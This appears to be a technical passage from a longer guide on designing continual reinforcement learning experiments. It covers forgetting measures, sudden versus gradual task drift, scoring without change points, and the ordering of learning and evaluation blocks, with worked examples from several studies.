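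The agent used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each action at each junction and uses no neural network. It trained for 2,500 episodes on the original network and then 2,500 on an altered one, and Graham then scored it on the original again. He ran 100 trials for each of the three sizes. He measured forgetting as the absolute difference between the number of steps the agent took on the original network before and after the second round of training.

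The agent's score depends only on how many steps it takes, so path lengths don't affect it, only the connections between junctions. The natural distance is the graph edit distance, the smallest set of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns one network into the other, but it was too slow to compute. Graham instead averaged two geometric measures: a Wasserstein distance between the areas of the regions, and the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a junction in either network to the nearest junction in the other.

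The thesis found no statistically significant effect of task difference on forgetting. In the two smaller task sizes, forgetting was high for the most similar tasks, fell by about half as the difference grew, then rose again as the tasks became even less similar. The largest size had no visible trend. Individual results sometimes differed by thousands of steps. Graham suggests that task size and the degree of difference may act together, but calls the relationship unclear.

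This is weak evidence that distance doesn't matter, because the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The distance measure responds to changes the agent cannot detect. For example, moving a point may bend the paths but leave every connection intact, so the two tasks are identical for this agent even though the distance between them is above zero. Also, few pairs had very small or very large distances, and average forgetting fluctuated most in those ranges.

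The forgetting score also has problems. It is the absolute difference between two route lengths, so an agent that improves after the second task counts as having forgotten. The agent also chose its actions partly at random during scoring, favouring those with higher values. With the settings in the thesis, an agent with perfect values that is 20 steps from the goal is only about 1.3 times as likely to step towards the goal as to step back. It could therefore take a long, wandering route without having forgotten anything, and this random variation makes the score nearly always above zero.

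Supervised learning studies differ on how forgetting changes with the similarity between tasks. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports experiments in which a network learned a first classification task, then four others, and finally one that shared some of the first task's classes. Forgetting of the first task increased with the number of classes that the first and final tasks did not share. Graham cites two earlier studies of neural networks, from 2020 and 2021, in which forgetting was greatest at intermediate similarity. A test needs variants at near, intermediate and far distances to distinguish a steady increase from a peak in the middle, because two distances cannot reveal a peak between them.

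The simplest such test for the collecting agent changes one setting in steps, such as the reward for red objects from −1 to +1 while blue stays at +1, and plots forgetting against that setting. The designer can give every step the same number of lifetimes, keep the sign of each change in score, and have the frozen agent always take its preferred action. Policy overlap would then show where along the scale the best behaviour changes. In the corridor, the best behaviour stays the same while red is still a penalty, so a jump in forgetting once red's reward becomes positive would not be surprising, even though the reward steps are equal.

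## Introducing the change suddenly or gradually

A designer can switch between two task variants suddenly or gradually. For example, the light in the collecting field can fall from 1.0 to 0.2 between one episode and the next, or decrease a little at a time over a thousand episodes. The two curricula start and end with the same variants, but their results can differ because an agent may cope well with a gradual change and badly with a sudden one, or the reverse.

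### Four schedules

Let c_old and c_new be the parameter vectors of the two variants, and let k count episodes from the start of the change. In the first three schedules below, the variant in episode k is

c(k) = c_old + α(k) × (c_new − c_old)

where α(k) is the share of the change completed so far, from 0 to 1. The example values are for light that falls from 1.0 to 0.2, with K = 500, N = 4, H = 250 and D = 1,000. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean "rounded down".

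| Schedule | Rule | Light in episode 300 | Light in episode 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| single switch at episode K | α(k) = 0 if k < K, otherwise 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| staircase of N steps, H episodes apart | α(k) = min(N, ⌊k/H⌋) / N | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| continuous movement over D episodes | α(k) = min(1, k/D) | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| mixture over D episodes | c(k) = c_new with probability min(1, k/D), otherwise c_old | 0.2 with probability 0.3, otherwise 1.0 | 0.2 with probability 0.6, otherwise 1.0 |

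A staircase schedule with one jump is a single switch, and one with a thousand jumps, one episode apart, is the continuous movement. A designer can therefore vary how abrupt the change is by varying the number of jumps while holding everything else constant. Lee and colleagues' rewards also followed a staircase, rising by 2 percent every 100,000 steps with no final level.

In the mixture, every episode has either the old light or the new one, and only their proportions change. Because it needs no intermediate variant, it is the only one of the gradual schedules that works for any pair of variants. For example, it can switch an agent from a colour camera to a depth camera, which have nothing halfway between them.

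When variants conflict, the choice between movement and mixture strongly affects how much an agent can earn. Halfway through a continuous movement from B to B-reversed, both objects are worth 0, so no agent can earn anything. Halfway through a mixture, half of the episodes are B and half are B-reversed, and the agent described earlier, which switches colour after losing a point, still averages 19 points out of 20. A frozen agent without memory averages 0 in both cases.

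Drift need not have an end point. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, moved a physical setting along a noisy sine wave, which in its simplest form is

c(k) = m + A sin(2πk/P) + noise

with midpoint m, swing A and period P. They also used a non-periodic version and an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull back towards its average:

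c(k + 1) = c(k) + θ(m − c(k)) + σε(k)

Here θ is the strength of the pull, σ is the size of the random steps, and ε(k) is a new random number. The sine wave returns to old values on a fixed schedule, while the random walk returns to them at unpredictable times.

All these formulas change the variant only between episodes. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, made the same assumption and called it a possibly unrealistic limitation. To make the floor slippery in the middle of an episode, a designer can count steps instead of episodes, but the agent then has to notice the change while acting.

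### A smooth change can flip the best choice

In this illustrative example, each episode offers one choice between a blue object and a green one. At first blue pays out with probability 0.8 and green with probability 0.2. Over 1,000 episodes the two probabilities cross in a straight line, so that blue ends at 0.2 and green at 0.8:

blue: 0.8 − 0.6k/1,000  green: 0.2 + 0.6k/1,000

Blue is the better choice until episode 500, when both rewards are 0.5, and green is better after that. The best policy switches completely at that episode, even though the rewards change gradually.

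An agent that never adapts keeps choosing blue. After the crossing, the gap between green and blue grows from 0 to 0.6 over 500 episodes, an average of 0.3, so the agent loses about 500 × 0.3 = 150 successes. If the payouts swap suddenly at episode 500, the gap is 0.6 from the start, and the agent loses 500 × 0.6 = 300 successes over the next 500 episodes.

| | Linear crossing | Sudden swap at episode 500 |
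|---|---|---|
| successes for an agent that always makes the best choice | 650 | 800 |
| successes for an agent that always chooses blue | 500 | 500 |
| loss for the agent that always chooses blue | 150 | 300 |
| loss for an agent that switches to green 100 episodes late | 6 | 60 |

The agent that doesn't adapt gets the same 500 successes under both schedules. Its loss is smaller under the linear crossing only because the best possible score is lower there. The schedules differ more in the last row, where adapting 100 episodes late causes a tenth as much loss when the change is gradual, because the wrong choice is hardly worse than the right one just after the crossing.

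For the same reason, the right moment to switch objects is harder to find under the gradual schedule. At episode 600 the payouts are 0.44 and 0.56, and an agent would need about 140 tries of each object before the gap between them was twice its standard error. After the sudden swap it needs about four of each. But the gradual schedule gives an early warning, since blue's payout falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.5 before the best choice changes. An agent that tracks its own success rate could start trying green in time.

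Some smooth changes have no such crossing. If a target moves a few centimetres per episode, the best path moves slightly too, and an agent can follow it with small corrections. Before choosing a schedule, a designer should therefore work out where along it the best policy changes, and whether it changes abruptly or gradually there.

### Does a sudden change do more damage?

The most direct comparison comes from supervised learning. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most studies of lost plasticity switch tasks abruptly, so it was unclear how much of the loss was due to the abruptness. They kept the tasks the same and varied only the transition.

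In one of Liu and Mou's tests, a small network memorises random labels for a set of handwritten digits, and each new task gives the same images new random labels. With abrupt switches and no protective method, training accuracy fell from 100 percent to the level of random guessing after 50 tasks. To make the switch gradual, Liu and Mou blended the labels using a parameter α. As α rises from 0 to 0.5, the weight on an image's old label shifts until all classes have equal weight, and from 0.5 to 1 the weight shifts to the new label. With ten classes and α = 0.25, the old label has a weight of 0.55 and each of the others has 0.05.

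They then varied the step by which α rises. With a step of 1, an abrupt switch, accuracy fell sharply after about 20 tasks. A step of 0.5 helped somewhat, and with a step of 0.02 the network kept nearly perfect accuracy throughout. A language task, in which a small text model learns a new cipher each time, showed the same pattern, although the abrupt version failed sooner, after 12 tasks. Each intermediate dataset in this task mixed a share 1 − α of old examples with a share α of new ones.

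Liu and Mou explain this through the loss landscape, the surface of errors that training tries to descend. An abrupt switch replaces the surface and may leave the network in a poor local minimum of the new one. If the surface shifts only slightly, the network stays in its old minimum and follows it as it moves. Their proof assumes that each change is nearly zero and that training reaches the minimum before the next change.

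This evidence is only suggestive for reinforcement learning. An agent rarely settles before the next change, and its data shift even when the environment does not, because a better policy leads it to new places. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that its measure of forgetting, based on inconsistency in a learner's predictions, jumps at abrupt task boundaries in continual learning, but that in reinforcement learning the data change continually. The contrast between sudden and gradual change may therefore be weaker for an agent than for a classifier. Part of the benefit of label blending may also come from something other than slowing the change. At the midpoint, every image has the same target, spread evenly over the labels, so the network has to give up its old answers before it learns new ones. The cipher result does not have this weakness, since its mixture has no blended targets.

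Gradual change can also make forgetting worse. *DRIFT* (2026) trained networks to classify the nodes of a graph while one task blended into the next, and varied how far neighbouring tasks overlapped. When the overlap rose from 0.04 to 0.92, average accuracy during learning rose from 10.6 to 21.9 percent for an unprotected network and from 30.3 to 34.1 percent for the method that forgot least. But forgetting also rose, from 37.6 to 48.0 percent for a method that replays old examples and from 38.4 to 53.9 percent for A-GEM, another method. The suggested reason is that mixed batches rehearse the old tasks for a while but also weaken the training signal for each of them. If forgetting is measured as the drop from an earlier accuracy, as it usually is, networks that learn more at first also have more to lose. Gradual change would therefore look better than sudden change to a designer who measures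 only how well the agent keeps up, but worse to one who measures only retention.

### Gradual drift in reinforcement learning

Chua and colleagues asked whether agents under continuous drift need more stability (protection of what they have learned) or more plasticity (the ability to learn new things). One of their environments is a set of four rooms seen from the agent's viewpoint. At each step, the environment may replace the agent's action with another one, and the probability of this drifts between 0 and 0.45 along a noisy sine wave. In the other four environments, the agent controls a simulated body, ranging from a two-legged runner to a humanoid. The body's mass is reset every ten episodes to a new value from a similar wave, so it changes in steps rather than continuously.

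The experiments compared ordinary agents with two groups of modified ones. One group restored plasticity, either by resetting the network's last layer once, halfway through training, or by continually resetting its least-used units. The other protected stability, with either elastic weight consolidation or synaptic consolidation, which links the working weights to a chain of copies that change more and more slowly. In both worlds the stability methods did better, over five random seeds. Continual resetting failed completely on the humanoid. The benefit of consolidation also depended on how much the mass changed. It was small at a quarter of the largest change the simulator could handle, and clearest at the full range.

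Chua and colleagues conclude that stability matters more when change is gradual. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they include no sudden version of the same mass changes, and the stability methods might have done better there too. The masses also keep returning to earlier values, so old skills become useful again, which favours methods that retain them whether change is sudden or gradual. A drift in one direction, like the falling light, would be a harder test. The four-rooms test also contains a sudden change, since the rewards for the green and yellow boxes swap every 5 million frames. The researchers inferred plasticity from the agents' scores and did not measure it directly.

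Matching the schedules is an easy control that would settle some of this. If a drift from one variant to another takes 1,000 episodes, the matching sudden curriculum switches at episode 500. Both then have the same average parameter value and the same total experience, and in the payout example the best choice changes at the same episode. The mixture matches them too, with about 500 episodes of each variant. If the agent then trains further on the final variant, every schedule ends under identical conditions, and any remaining difference in scores comes from the path to that variant.

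How fast a parameter drifts is a separate question from whether it jumps. Xie and colleagues studied drift speed with a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target it cannot see. Each episode lasts 150 steps, and between episodes they moved the target around a circle by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 radians. A full lap takes about 31 episodes at the slowest rate and about 8 at the fastest.

Their agent, LILAC, summarises each episode in a few hidden numbers, learns how those numbers change between episodes, and acts on a prediction for the next one. Its performance hardly depended on the speed. It matched soft actor-critic, the algorithm it builds on, when the target was fixed, but did somewhat worse when the target moved. The researchers attributed this to imprecise predictions. With a moving target, plain soft actor-critic mixed experience from all the target positions and learned an averaged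 behaviour. The comparison used only three random seeds per method.

The result depends on the target's regular path. An agent that always went to the previous episode's target would miss by about 0.02 units at the slowest speed and 0.08 at the fastest, on a circle of radius 0.1, so speed would matter a lot. LILAC avoids this lag because it can learn how the target moves. A random walk is less predictable, so speed would probably matter more. A designer who wants to test tracking rather than prediction should therefore use an irregular drift or change the drift's direction between lifetimes.

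### Scoring when there is no before and after

Many scores can only be computed if the task changes at a clear point. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained agents to open a door with a yellow key, then changed the lock at step 5,000,000 so that only the blue key worked. Two of his scores depend on this switch. One counts the steps from the switch until the agent's performance settles again, and the other adds the final reward on the old task to the area under the reward curve on the new one.

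A gradual schedule has no such line. If the agent in the payout example switches to green at episode 600, it took 600 episodes to adapt counting from the start of the drift, or 100 counting from the crossing. Counting from the end of the drift, it adapted 400 episodes early. Only the crossing gives a sensible answer, and the designer can find it exactly only because the example is so simple.

One substitute is a set of fixed probe variants. The designer picks a few points along the path, such as light levels of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and regularly tests a frozen copy of the agent on all of them. The scores at 1.0 show how much the agent remembers from the start, and the scores at 0.2 show how well it is prepared for the darker variants ahead. Probing can take many episodes. With three probes, 50 episodes per probe, and a test every 100 episodes, including at the start and end, a 1,000-episode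 drift needs 1,650 evaluation episodes, more than the agent's whole training. The drift also has to pause during the tests, or the environment will have changed by the time the agent resumes training.

Probes work well for drifts in which the old behaviour stays valid, such as dimming light, but they mislead when the best choice reverses. At episode 1,000, an agent that has correctly switched to green succeeds only 20 percent of the time on a probe with the original payouts, which looks like severe forgetting. As with any real drift, losing the old behaviour is a fault only if the old conditions will return.

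Another substitute is tracking error, also called dynamic regret, which adds up the agent's shortfall from the best possible return at every moment:

loss = Σ [J*(c(k)) − J(k)]

Here J*(c(k)) is the best expected return on the variant in episode k, and J(k) is the agent's expected return. The figures of 150 and 300 above are losses of this kind. The loss has to compare the agent with the best choice in each episode. If it used the best single choice for all 1,000 episodes, an agent that always takes blue would have a loss of zero, because always taking blue and always taking green both earn 500 successes.

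In most worlds J* is unknown and the designer has to estimate it. Xie and colleagues trained a reference agent that could see the true goal. The designer can also train single-task experts at several points along the path and interpolate between their scores, but experts at the two ends are not enough. In the payout example, an expert succeeds 80 percent of the time at either end and only 50 percent in the middle. Interpolating between the ends would give 80 percent throughout, which would put the loss of the agent that always takes blue at 300 instead of 150.

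The simplest score is the total reward over the agent's lifetime, or its running average. It doesn't require a change point or an expert, and Chua and colleagues used it in the form of the area under the return curve. But it mixes early learning, adaptation and the changing difficulty of the world, so returns may fall because the agent is failing or only because the light is getting dimmer. Total reward is therefore a fair way to compare agents on the same drift, but not to compare a gradual schedule with a sudden one, since the best possible totals differ (650 against 800 in the example). Running a frozen copy alongside the learner helps, because the gap between the two shows how much continued learning contributes at each moment.

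### Are tasks with boundaries truly continual?

In *The Cell Must Go On*, Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2025) object to sequences of tasks altogether. They argue that hand-made switches between tasks mostly represent sudden outside shifts unrelated to the agent's actions, while many real environments change gradually as agents interact with them. They add that sequences built from ordinary tasks still rely on episodes.

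Meinert and colleagues object for a different reason. They want an agent to learn during one unbroken lifetime, with no task labels, boundary signals or resets. A reset can refill resources, undo the agent's changes to its world or rescue it from a bad position. If the agent isn't told about the reset, a world with constant laws can look inconsistent, for instance when a used-up resource reappears. They don't object to sudden change itself. They count Anand and Precup's run in JellyBeanWorld as meeting all three conditions, although its rewards swap abruptly, because the agent received no signal and the world never restarted.

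A test designer can address most of these complaints within a planned curriculum by changing variants gradually, withholding the signals and letting the world keep running between variants. But a scripted curriculum still does not respond to the agent. Mohamed and colleagues built AgarCL, based on the online game Agar.io, to provide changes that do. The agent controls a cell in a closed arena, grows by eating pellets and smaller cells, and earns a reward equal to its change in mass. As it grows, it slows down and its view widens. Its speed is 100 divided by mass to the power 0.439, so a cell of mass 1,000 moves about five times more slowly than a new cell of mass 25. When a larger cell eats the agent, the agent starts again small, but the larger cell keeps the mass it gained and the arena keeps running.

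AgarCL's rules stay constant, and the agent's progress, rather than an outside schedule, determines which part of the world it faces. This fits the view of a curriculum as a single world with a hidden state. However, it makes agents harder to compare, as with the robot whose joints wear out with use. An agent that grows quickly experiences slow movement and a wide view early, while a poor one may never experience them.

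Mohamed and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic on the full game for 160 million frames, with ten runs each, and none learned an effective policy. They deliberately did not tune the agents for runs of that length and instead reused settings that had worked in a smaller version of the game, so better settings might have helped. PPO did learn in an easier version with more food. When they froze its policy after 32 or 48 million frames, it played competitively at first but later collapsed, which is good evidence that agents benefit from continuing to learn in this version. With four rival cells instead of eight, the frozen policy did not collapse.

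Results from the same easier version provide some evidence against Chua and colleagues' finding. Plain PPO began to decline before 100 million frames, while versions with methods for restoring plasticity did not, though their results varied widely. These runs were far longer than the 2 million steps Chua and colleagues gave their simulated bodies, so agents may take longer than that to lose plasticity, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell. Since none of the plasticity methods played well, Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the main obstacles in AgarCL lie elsewhere, including in exploration and long-delayed rewards.

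The main argument for controlled blocks is that such results are hard to explain. Despite their objections, Meinert and colleagues grant that predefined sequences allow reproducible measurements of forgetting and transfer. They observe that in a rich world, one cannot tell from a high score which abilities produced it, and a low score is just as hard to diagnose without controlled variations. An agent that fails in AgarCL may have forgotten how to move when small, explored too little, or failed to connect a reward to an action it took long before.

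Mohamed and colleagues therefore made small games as controls, each isolating one difficulty, and tuned the agents separately for each game. When pellets lay along a square path and the agent's cell lost no mass over time, all three algorithms played about as well as a person. Adding the loss of mass cut their scores to roughly half the human level. When the square-path games ran without episode resets, no agent succeeded, because an agent that lost sight of the path seldom found it again. Mohamed and colleagues conclude from the small games that the trade-off between stability and plasticity cannot be the whole reason AgarCL is hard.

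A persistent world can also contain planned change. Meinert and colleagues propose a grid world in which the agent collects food and also earns reward from a band of light that moves across the map. At time t, the light reward at a point is

½ [1 + cos(2π(d/λ + t/T))]

where d is the point's distance along the direction of the wave, λ the spacing between bright bands and T the time one cycle takes. The reward for standing anywhere drifts smoothly between 0 and 1, with no boundary or reset, and the light moves in the same way whatever the agent does. Meinert and colleagues have not yet compared agents in this world, but the formula already supplies two reference points for the light reward. An agent that keeps up with a bright band earns 1 per step, and one that stands still averages 0.5.

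## Ordering the learning blocks and placing the evaluation blocks

The designer has to arrange the variants into learning blocks, set the length of each block, and decide when to stop and score the agent. Any of these choices can change the result, even with the same variants and agents.

### Condensed, dispersed and alternating schedules

In DARPA's lifelong learning programme, Baker and colleagues used two main schedules. In a condensed schedule, the agent trains on each variant once, in a block long enough to master it. A dispersed schedule splits the same total experience into three rounds. Each round includes every variant once, in blocks about a third as long, and has its own random order.

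Here are both schedules for variants A to D, with 900 episodes of learning per variant (an illustrative number):

| Schedule | Learning blocks, in order | Episodes per block | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| condensed | B, C, A, D | 900 | 3 |
| dispersed | B, C, A, D, then C, D, B, A, then D, A, C, B | 300 | 11 |

Both add up to 3,600 episodes. Neither begins A, B, C, D, which runs roughly from easy to hard, like a teaching curriculum.

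A condensed schedule is useful for testing retention over long gaps. After the agent finishes B, it trains on other variants for 2,700 episodes, and its final score on B shows how much it has retained. D comes last, so the agent has no time to forget it, and comparing the final scores on B and D would confuse forgetting with position in the sequence. The agent also never returns to a variant, so the designer can't measure relearning.

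A dispersed schedule brings every variant back twice, so the designer can compare the agent's score when a variant returns with its score at the end of the previous block, and count the episodes the agent needs to regain that level. The gaps between a variant's blocks are shorter and uneven. In the schedule above, 1,500 episodes separate the first two blocks of B, while D returns after only 300. Random orders can also put the same variant at the end of one round and the start of the next, which gives the agent 600 episodes without a switch. With four variants, this happens at one join in four on average.

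The difference between an agent's scores on the two schedules has several causes, so it does not measure the effect of switching alone. The agent has to readjust after every switch, the other variants interfere with what it knows, and a short block may end before it has learned much. To remove the effect of short blocks, the designer can run a dispersed schedule with full blocks of 900 episodes. Its first round is then a condensed schedule, and the later rounds show what happens when the agent returns to variants it had mastered. This takes three times as much training.

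Relearning is also hard to summarize in a single score. Baker and colleagues tried fitting a line to an agent's recovery times over its lifetime to see whether it recovered faster with experience. This was difficult because some agents never returned to their earlier level of performance, and noise made it hard to tell when the others had.

An alternating schedule switches between two variants, such as B and B-reversed, for perhaps three blocks each. Each variant returns after a gap of one block, so the designer can see whether the agent adapts faster each time. This suits real drifts, in which the agent has to replace a behaviour and later restore it. But the schedule covers only one pair, and the agent can learn to predict the switches.

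### How long a block should last

Fendley and colleagues let designers limit a block in either steps or episodes, since the better unit depends on the application. With a limit in episodes, agents can get very different amounts of practice. In the programme's driving simulator, for example, a collision ended the episode. In a block of 300 episodes, an agent that drives for 200 steps per episode would get 60,000 steps of practice, while one that crashes after 50 would get 15,000 (illustrative numbers). A skilled agent can also get less practice than a weak one, for example when a collecting episode ends once the last blue object is gone.

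A step limit gives all agents equal practice, so it is usually the better choice for learning blocks. An episode limit works better for evaluation blocks, because the score is an average return per episode. A step limit can cut off the last episode, and discarding that episode biases the average towards short episodes, because long ones are more likely to be cut off.

The designer of a forgetting test also has to consider how much old experience the agent stores. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in perpendicular, 25-degree diagonal, 50-degree diagonal and parallel spaces, with 500,000 steps for each kind. They compared PPO, which throws away its experience after each round of updates; soft actor-critic, which keeps a replay buffer, here of 1 million steps;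 and Drama, which learns a world model and trains a PPO agent inside it.

PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after training switched from that task to the second one. Soft actor-critic kept its skill until about step 1.25 million because its replay buffer still held data from the first task. The buffer filled up at step 1 million, and new experience then began to replace the oldest. Half of the perpendicular parking data was gone by step 1.25 million, and all of it was gone by step 1.5 million.

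If the curriculum had stopped after two blocks, soft actor-critic would have appeared not to forget. A dispersed schedule with blocks a third as long could also have hidden the forgetting. At most six blocks, or about 1 million steps, would separate two visits to the same task, so the buffer would almost always hold some experience of all four tasks. To test what the network itself retains, the designer has to make the gaps between visits longer than the buffer, and should report both lengths.

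### Where the evaluation blocks go

Baker and colleagues begin every lifetime with an evaluation block and place another after every learning block. Each evaluation block covers all the tasks. The designer needs the first one as a baseline. If an agent scores well on task C after training on task B, the designer can credit the training on B only if the agent did worse on C beforehand.

For N variants and L learning blocks, this plan requires

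N × (L + 1)

tests. With four variants, the condensed schedule needs 4 × 5 = 20 tests and the dispersed one needs 4 × 13 = 52. At 50 episodes per test, that comes to 1,000 and 2,600 evaluation episodes, and the second figure is 72 percent of the 3,600 episodes of learning. The cost rises quickly with more variants. Ten variants need 110 tests in a condensed schedule and 310 in a dispersed one.

If the designer drops the opening evaluation block and tests only the variants the agent has already met, the condensed schedule needs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 tests, half as many. The dispersed schedule still needs 42, a small saving, because the agent has met every variant by the end of the first round. With either schedule, the designer can no longer measure forward transfer.

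In a dispersed schedule, the designer can reduce testing by evaluating only the variant the agent has just trained on and the one it will train on next. That takes two tests per learning block, or 24 in all. Each visit to a variant then has a score before and after it, so the designer can measure how much the agent lost over every gap between visits, but cannot tell which of the blocks in between caused the loss.

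Tests at block boundaries also miss anything that happens inside a block. Pusch and colleagues saw the stability gap because they tested every 15 steps. But frequent testing has to be limited because it uses many episodes. In their single-task runs, Nolle and colleagues tested every 10,000 steps on 30 episodes. Testing all four parking tasks at that rate over 2 million steps would take 24,000 episodes per run. Each score would still be imprecise, since a success rate near 50 percent measured on 30 episodes has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

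### Keeping the tests from changing the agent

An evaluation block can affect the agent even when its weights are frozen. Many agents also store experience in a buffer, keep running averages to rescale their observations, reduce their exploration as steps go by, or carry a memory from one step to the next. Any of these can change during a test.

*System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Sur, Faber and colleagues, 2022) describes a StarCraft system in which one version of the agent monitors its observations for sudden changes and pauses to consolidate what it has learned when it detects one. If that detector kept running through an evaluation block covering several tasks, it could treat each new test as a change of task and trigger consolidation, which could change the agent during testing. The safest method is to save a complete copy of the agent, run the tests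 on the copy, and then delete it. If the software does not allow this, the tester can compare the agent's saved state before and after the block to check whether it changed.

Tella signals to the agent whether a block is for learning or evaluation, so the agent's code can switch off learning and exploration during evaluation. Hiding the rewards guards against code that fails to do this, but it also hides the cue that separates B from B-reversed. Tella can also automatically insert the same evaluation block between all the learning blocks, so the designer writes it once and cannot accidentally test different things at different points.

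### What the schedule did to DARPA's driving agent

The best direct comparison of the two main schedules comes from Baker and colleagues' evaluation of a driving system, which used three tasks with two variants each, in an order that varied at random between lifetimes. The next section defines the five scores. Higher is better for all of them. For performance maintenance (a measure of forgetting), 0 means no change, and for the other four, 1 means no difference. Relative performance and sample efficiency compare the agent with a single-task expert.

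| Average score | Condensed, 33 lifetimes | Dispersed, 30 lifetimes | 15 of the dispersed lifetimes | The same 15 with weaker protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| performance maintenance | −0.24 | −2.21 | −2.73 | 0.26 |
| forward transfer | 10.02 | 10.71 | 9.96 | 9.52 |
| backward transfer | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| relative performance | 2.49 | 1.85 | 1.57 | 2.07 |
| sample efficiency | 10.02 | 6.25 | 7.07 | 3.23 |

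Baker and colleagues write that all five scores were lower on the dispersed schedule, but the averages they report fell for only four, and forward transfer was slightly higher. The clearest drop was in relative performance, from 2.49 to 1.85 (p = 0.038), which is modest evidence when five scores are tested. Relative performance also varied widely between lifetimes, with a standard deviation of 1.31 on the condensed schedule. The 15 dispersed lifetimes in the fourth column averaged 1.57, compared with 1.85 for all 30 dispersed lifetimes.

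The team had several possible explanations and tested one. The system protects old skills by limiting changes to the weights that mattered for them, much as elastic weight consolidation does. It protected each skill equally strongly, however well the agent had learned it. The first blocks in a dispersed schedule are short, so the system may have been preserving half-learned skills and making it harder for later blocks to improve them.

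The team therefore cut the strength of the protection to a tenth and repeated 15 dispersed lifetimes. Relative performance rose from 1.57 to 2.07 (p = 0.022), and performance maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26, though the evidence for that change was weaker (p = 0.055). Sample efficiency fell by more than half (p = 0.0026), and forward transfer fell slightly. These results fit the explanation, but the table has no condensed lifetimes with weaker protection. Weaker protection might have helped there too, which would mean the original setting was too strong for this agent in both kinds of lifetime.

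### StarCraft, condensed and alternating

The StarCraft team used a condensed schedule of six tasks, each seen once, and an alternating schedule of two tasks, each seen three times. The six tasks were two variants of each of three small games, one about collecting minerals and two about fighting. The latest version of the system, which replays generated memories of old tasks, had a relative performance of 1.17 on the condensed schedule and 0.91 on the alternating one. Performance maintenance and backward transfer were also lower on the alternating schedule, at −6.13 against −3.05 and 0.87 against 1.00. Forward transfer was higher on the alternating schedule, at 1.85 against 1.42, but its standard deviation was 1.38.

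These gaps can't be attributed to the schedule alone, because the task sets differ. The alternating results average over pairs of tasks, and some pairs may conflict more than others. Sur and colleagues also describe learning phases of 2 million steps. If that applies to every block, the alternating agent trained three times as long on each task.

Sur and colleagues also ran a plain agent with no protection against forgetting, and its relative performance changed almost identically, from 1.14 condensed to 0.92 alternating. On this score, the choice of curriculum mattered far more than the choice of agent. For the reward at the end of the lifetime, as a share of what single-task experts earn, the choice of curriculum even changed which agent came out ahead:

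| Final reward relative to experts | Plain agent | Agent with replay |
|---|---|---|
| alternating | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| condensed | 0.64 | 0.80 |

This is likely because the plain agent had practised both tasks recently in the alternating curriculum, but had five blocks in which to forget the first task in the condensed one. A tester who ran only the alternating curriculum could have concluded that replay was not worth using, since the agent with replay took about two and a half times as long to run.

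### Reversing and scrambling the order

A designer can change the order of the tasks while keeping the schedule the same. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* does this with five tasks in small grid worlds. In its main sequence, the agent learns, in order, to navigate to a goal named in a text instruction, pick up objects, unlock a door with a key, move clutter out of the way, and chain several of these skills together. It then goes through all five tasks again. The second sequence reverses this order, and the third scrambles it: key, navigation, chain, pick-up, clutter. Everything else stays fixed, including each method's settings, and each method gets 20 runs per sequence.

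The study's own method, TeLAPA, stores an archive of varied policies for each task and tries out a few of them when a new task begins. To choose varied candidates, it uses a learned map of how policies behave, and it updates this map after every task. A simpler version keeps the map fixed. These are the average success rates for five of the ten methods:

| Method | Easy to hard | Reversed | Scrambled |
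|---|---|---|---|
| new network for every task | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| one network, trained on each task in turn | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| elastic weight consolidation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| TeLAPA with a fixed map | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| TeLAPA | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The agent in the first row is a control. It starts each task with a new network and carries nothing over, so the order cannot help or hurt it, and its score barely changes. The other methods' scores change a lot. TeLAPA came first in every order, so its lead did not depend on a favourable one. On returning to a task, it needed 3.35 million steps to reach a good standard in the easy-to-hard order, 1.60 million in the reversed order and 0.95 million in the scrambled one.

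The order did affect the explanation for that lead, because only the easy-to-hard sequences support the main text's claim that updating the map matters. In the main text's easy-to-hard order, the version with a fixed map scored 0.51, against 0.71 for the version that updates it. In the reversed and scrambled orders, the difference is only 0.01, well within the uncertainty of 0.04 on either score, and the fixed-map version moves from sixth place to second. The gap reappears in a longer sequence that adds three tasks to the easy-to-hard order (0.57 against 0.69).

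Surprisingly, several methods did worst in the order meant to build skills gradually. There is one theoretical reason not to expect an easy-to-hard order to be best. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) analyses a simple linear model and finds that the effect of similarity between two tasks depends on whether they are neighbours or far apart in the sequence. The paper also notes that a designer needs data from all the tasks beforehand to work out the best order, and an agent in the world would not have that data.

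Nolle and colleagues also reversed their parking sequence, so that the agents began with parallel parking. PPO and Drama again forgot after each switch, and soft actor-critic again retained earlier tasks while its replay buffer still held their data. But all three did worse on the diagonal and perpendicular tasks than they had in the forward order or when training on each task alone. In the forward order, PPO had learned the first three tasks and then lost an average of 90 percentage points of success on them by the end. The reversed order therefore impaired learning, in addition to the forgetting seen in both orders. Nolle and colleagues suggest that early training on parallel parking left a bias that made later tasks harder to learn.

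However, no agent learned parallel parking well even when trained on it alone, and PPO levelled off at about 60 percent success after 1 million steps. The reward depended on the car's heading, so a car in a good position but facing the wrong way had to turn around to earn full reward. Nolle and colleagues had tuned the agents' settings and the reward on perpendicular parking, the first task in the forward order. The reversed sequence therefore tested what happens when agents start with a badly specified task that they learn poorly. The averages also cover only five runs for PPO and soft actor-critic and three for Drama.

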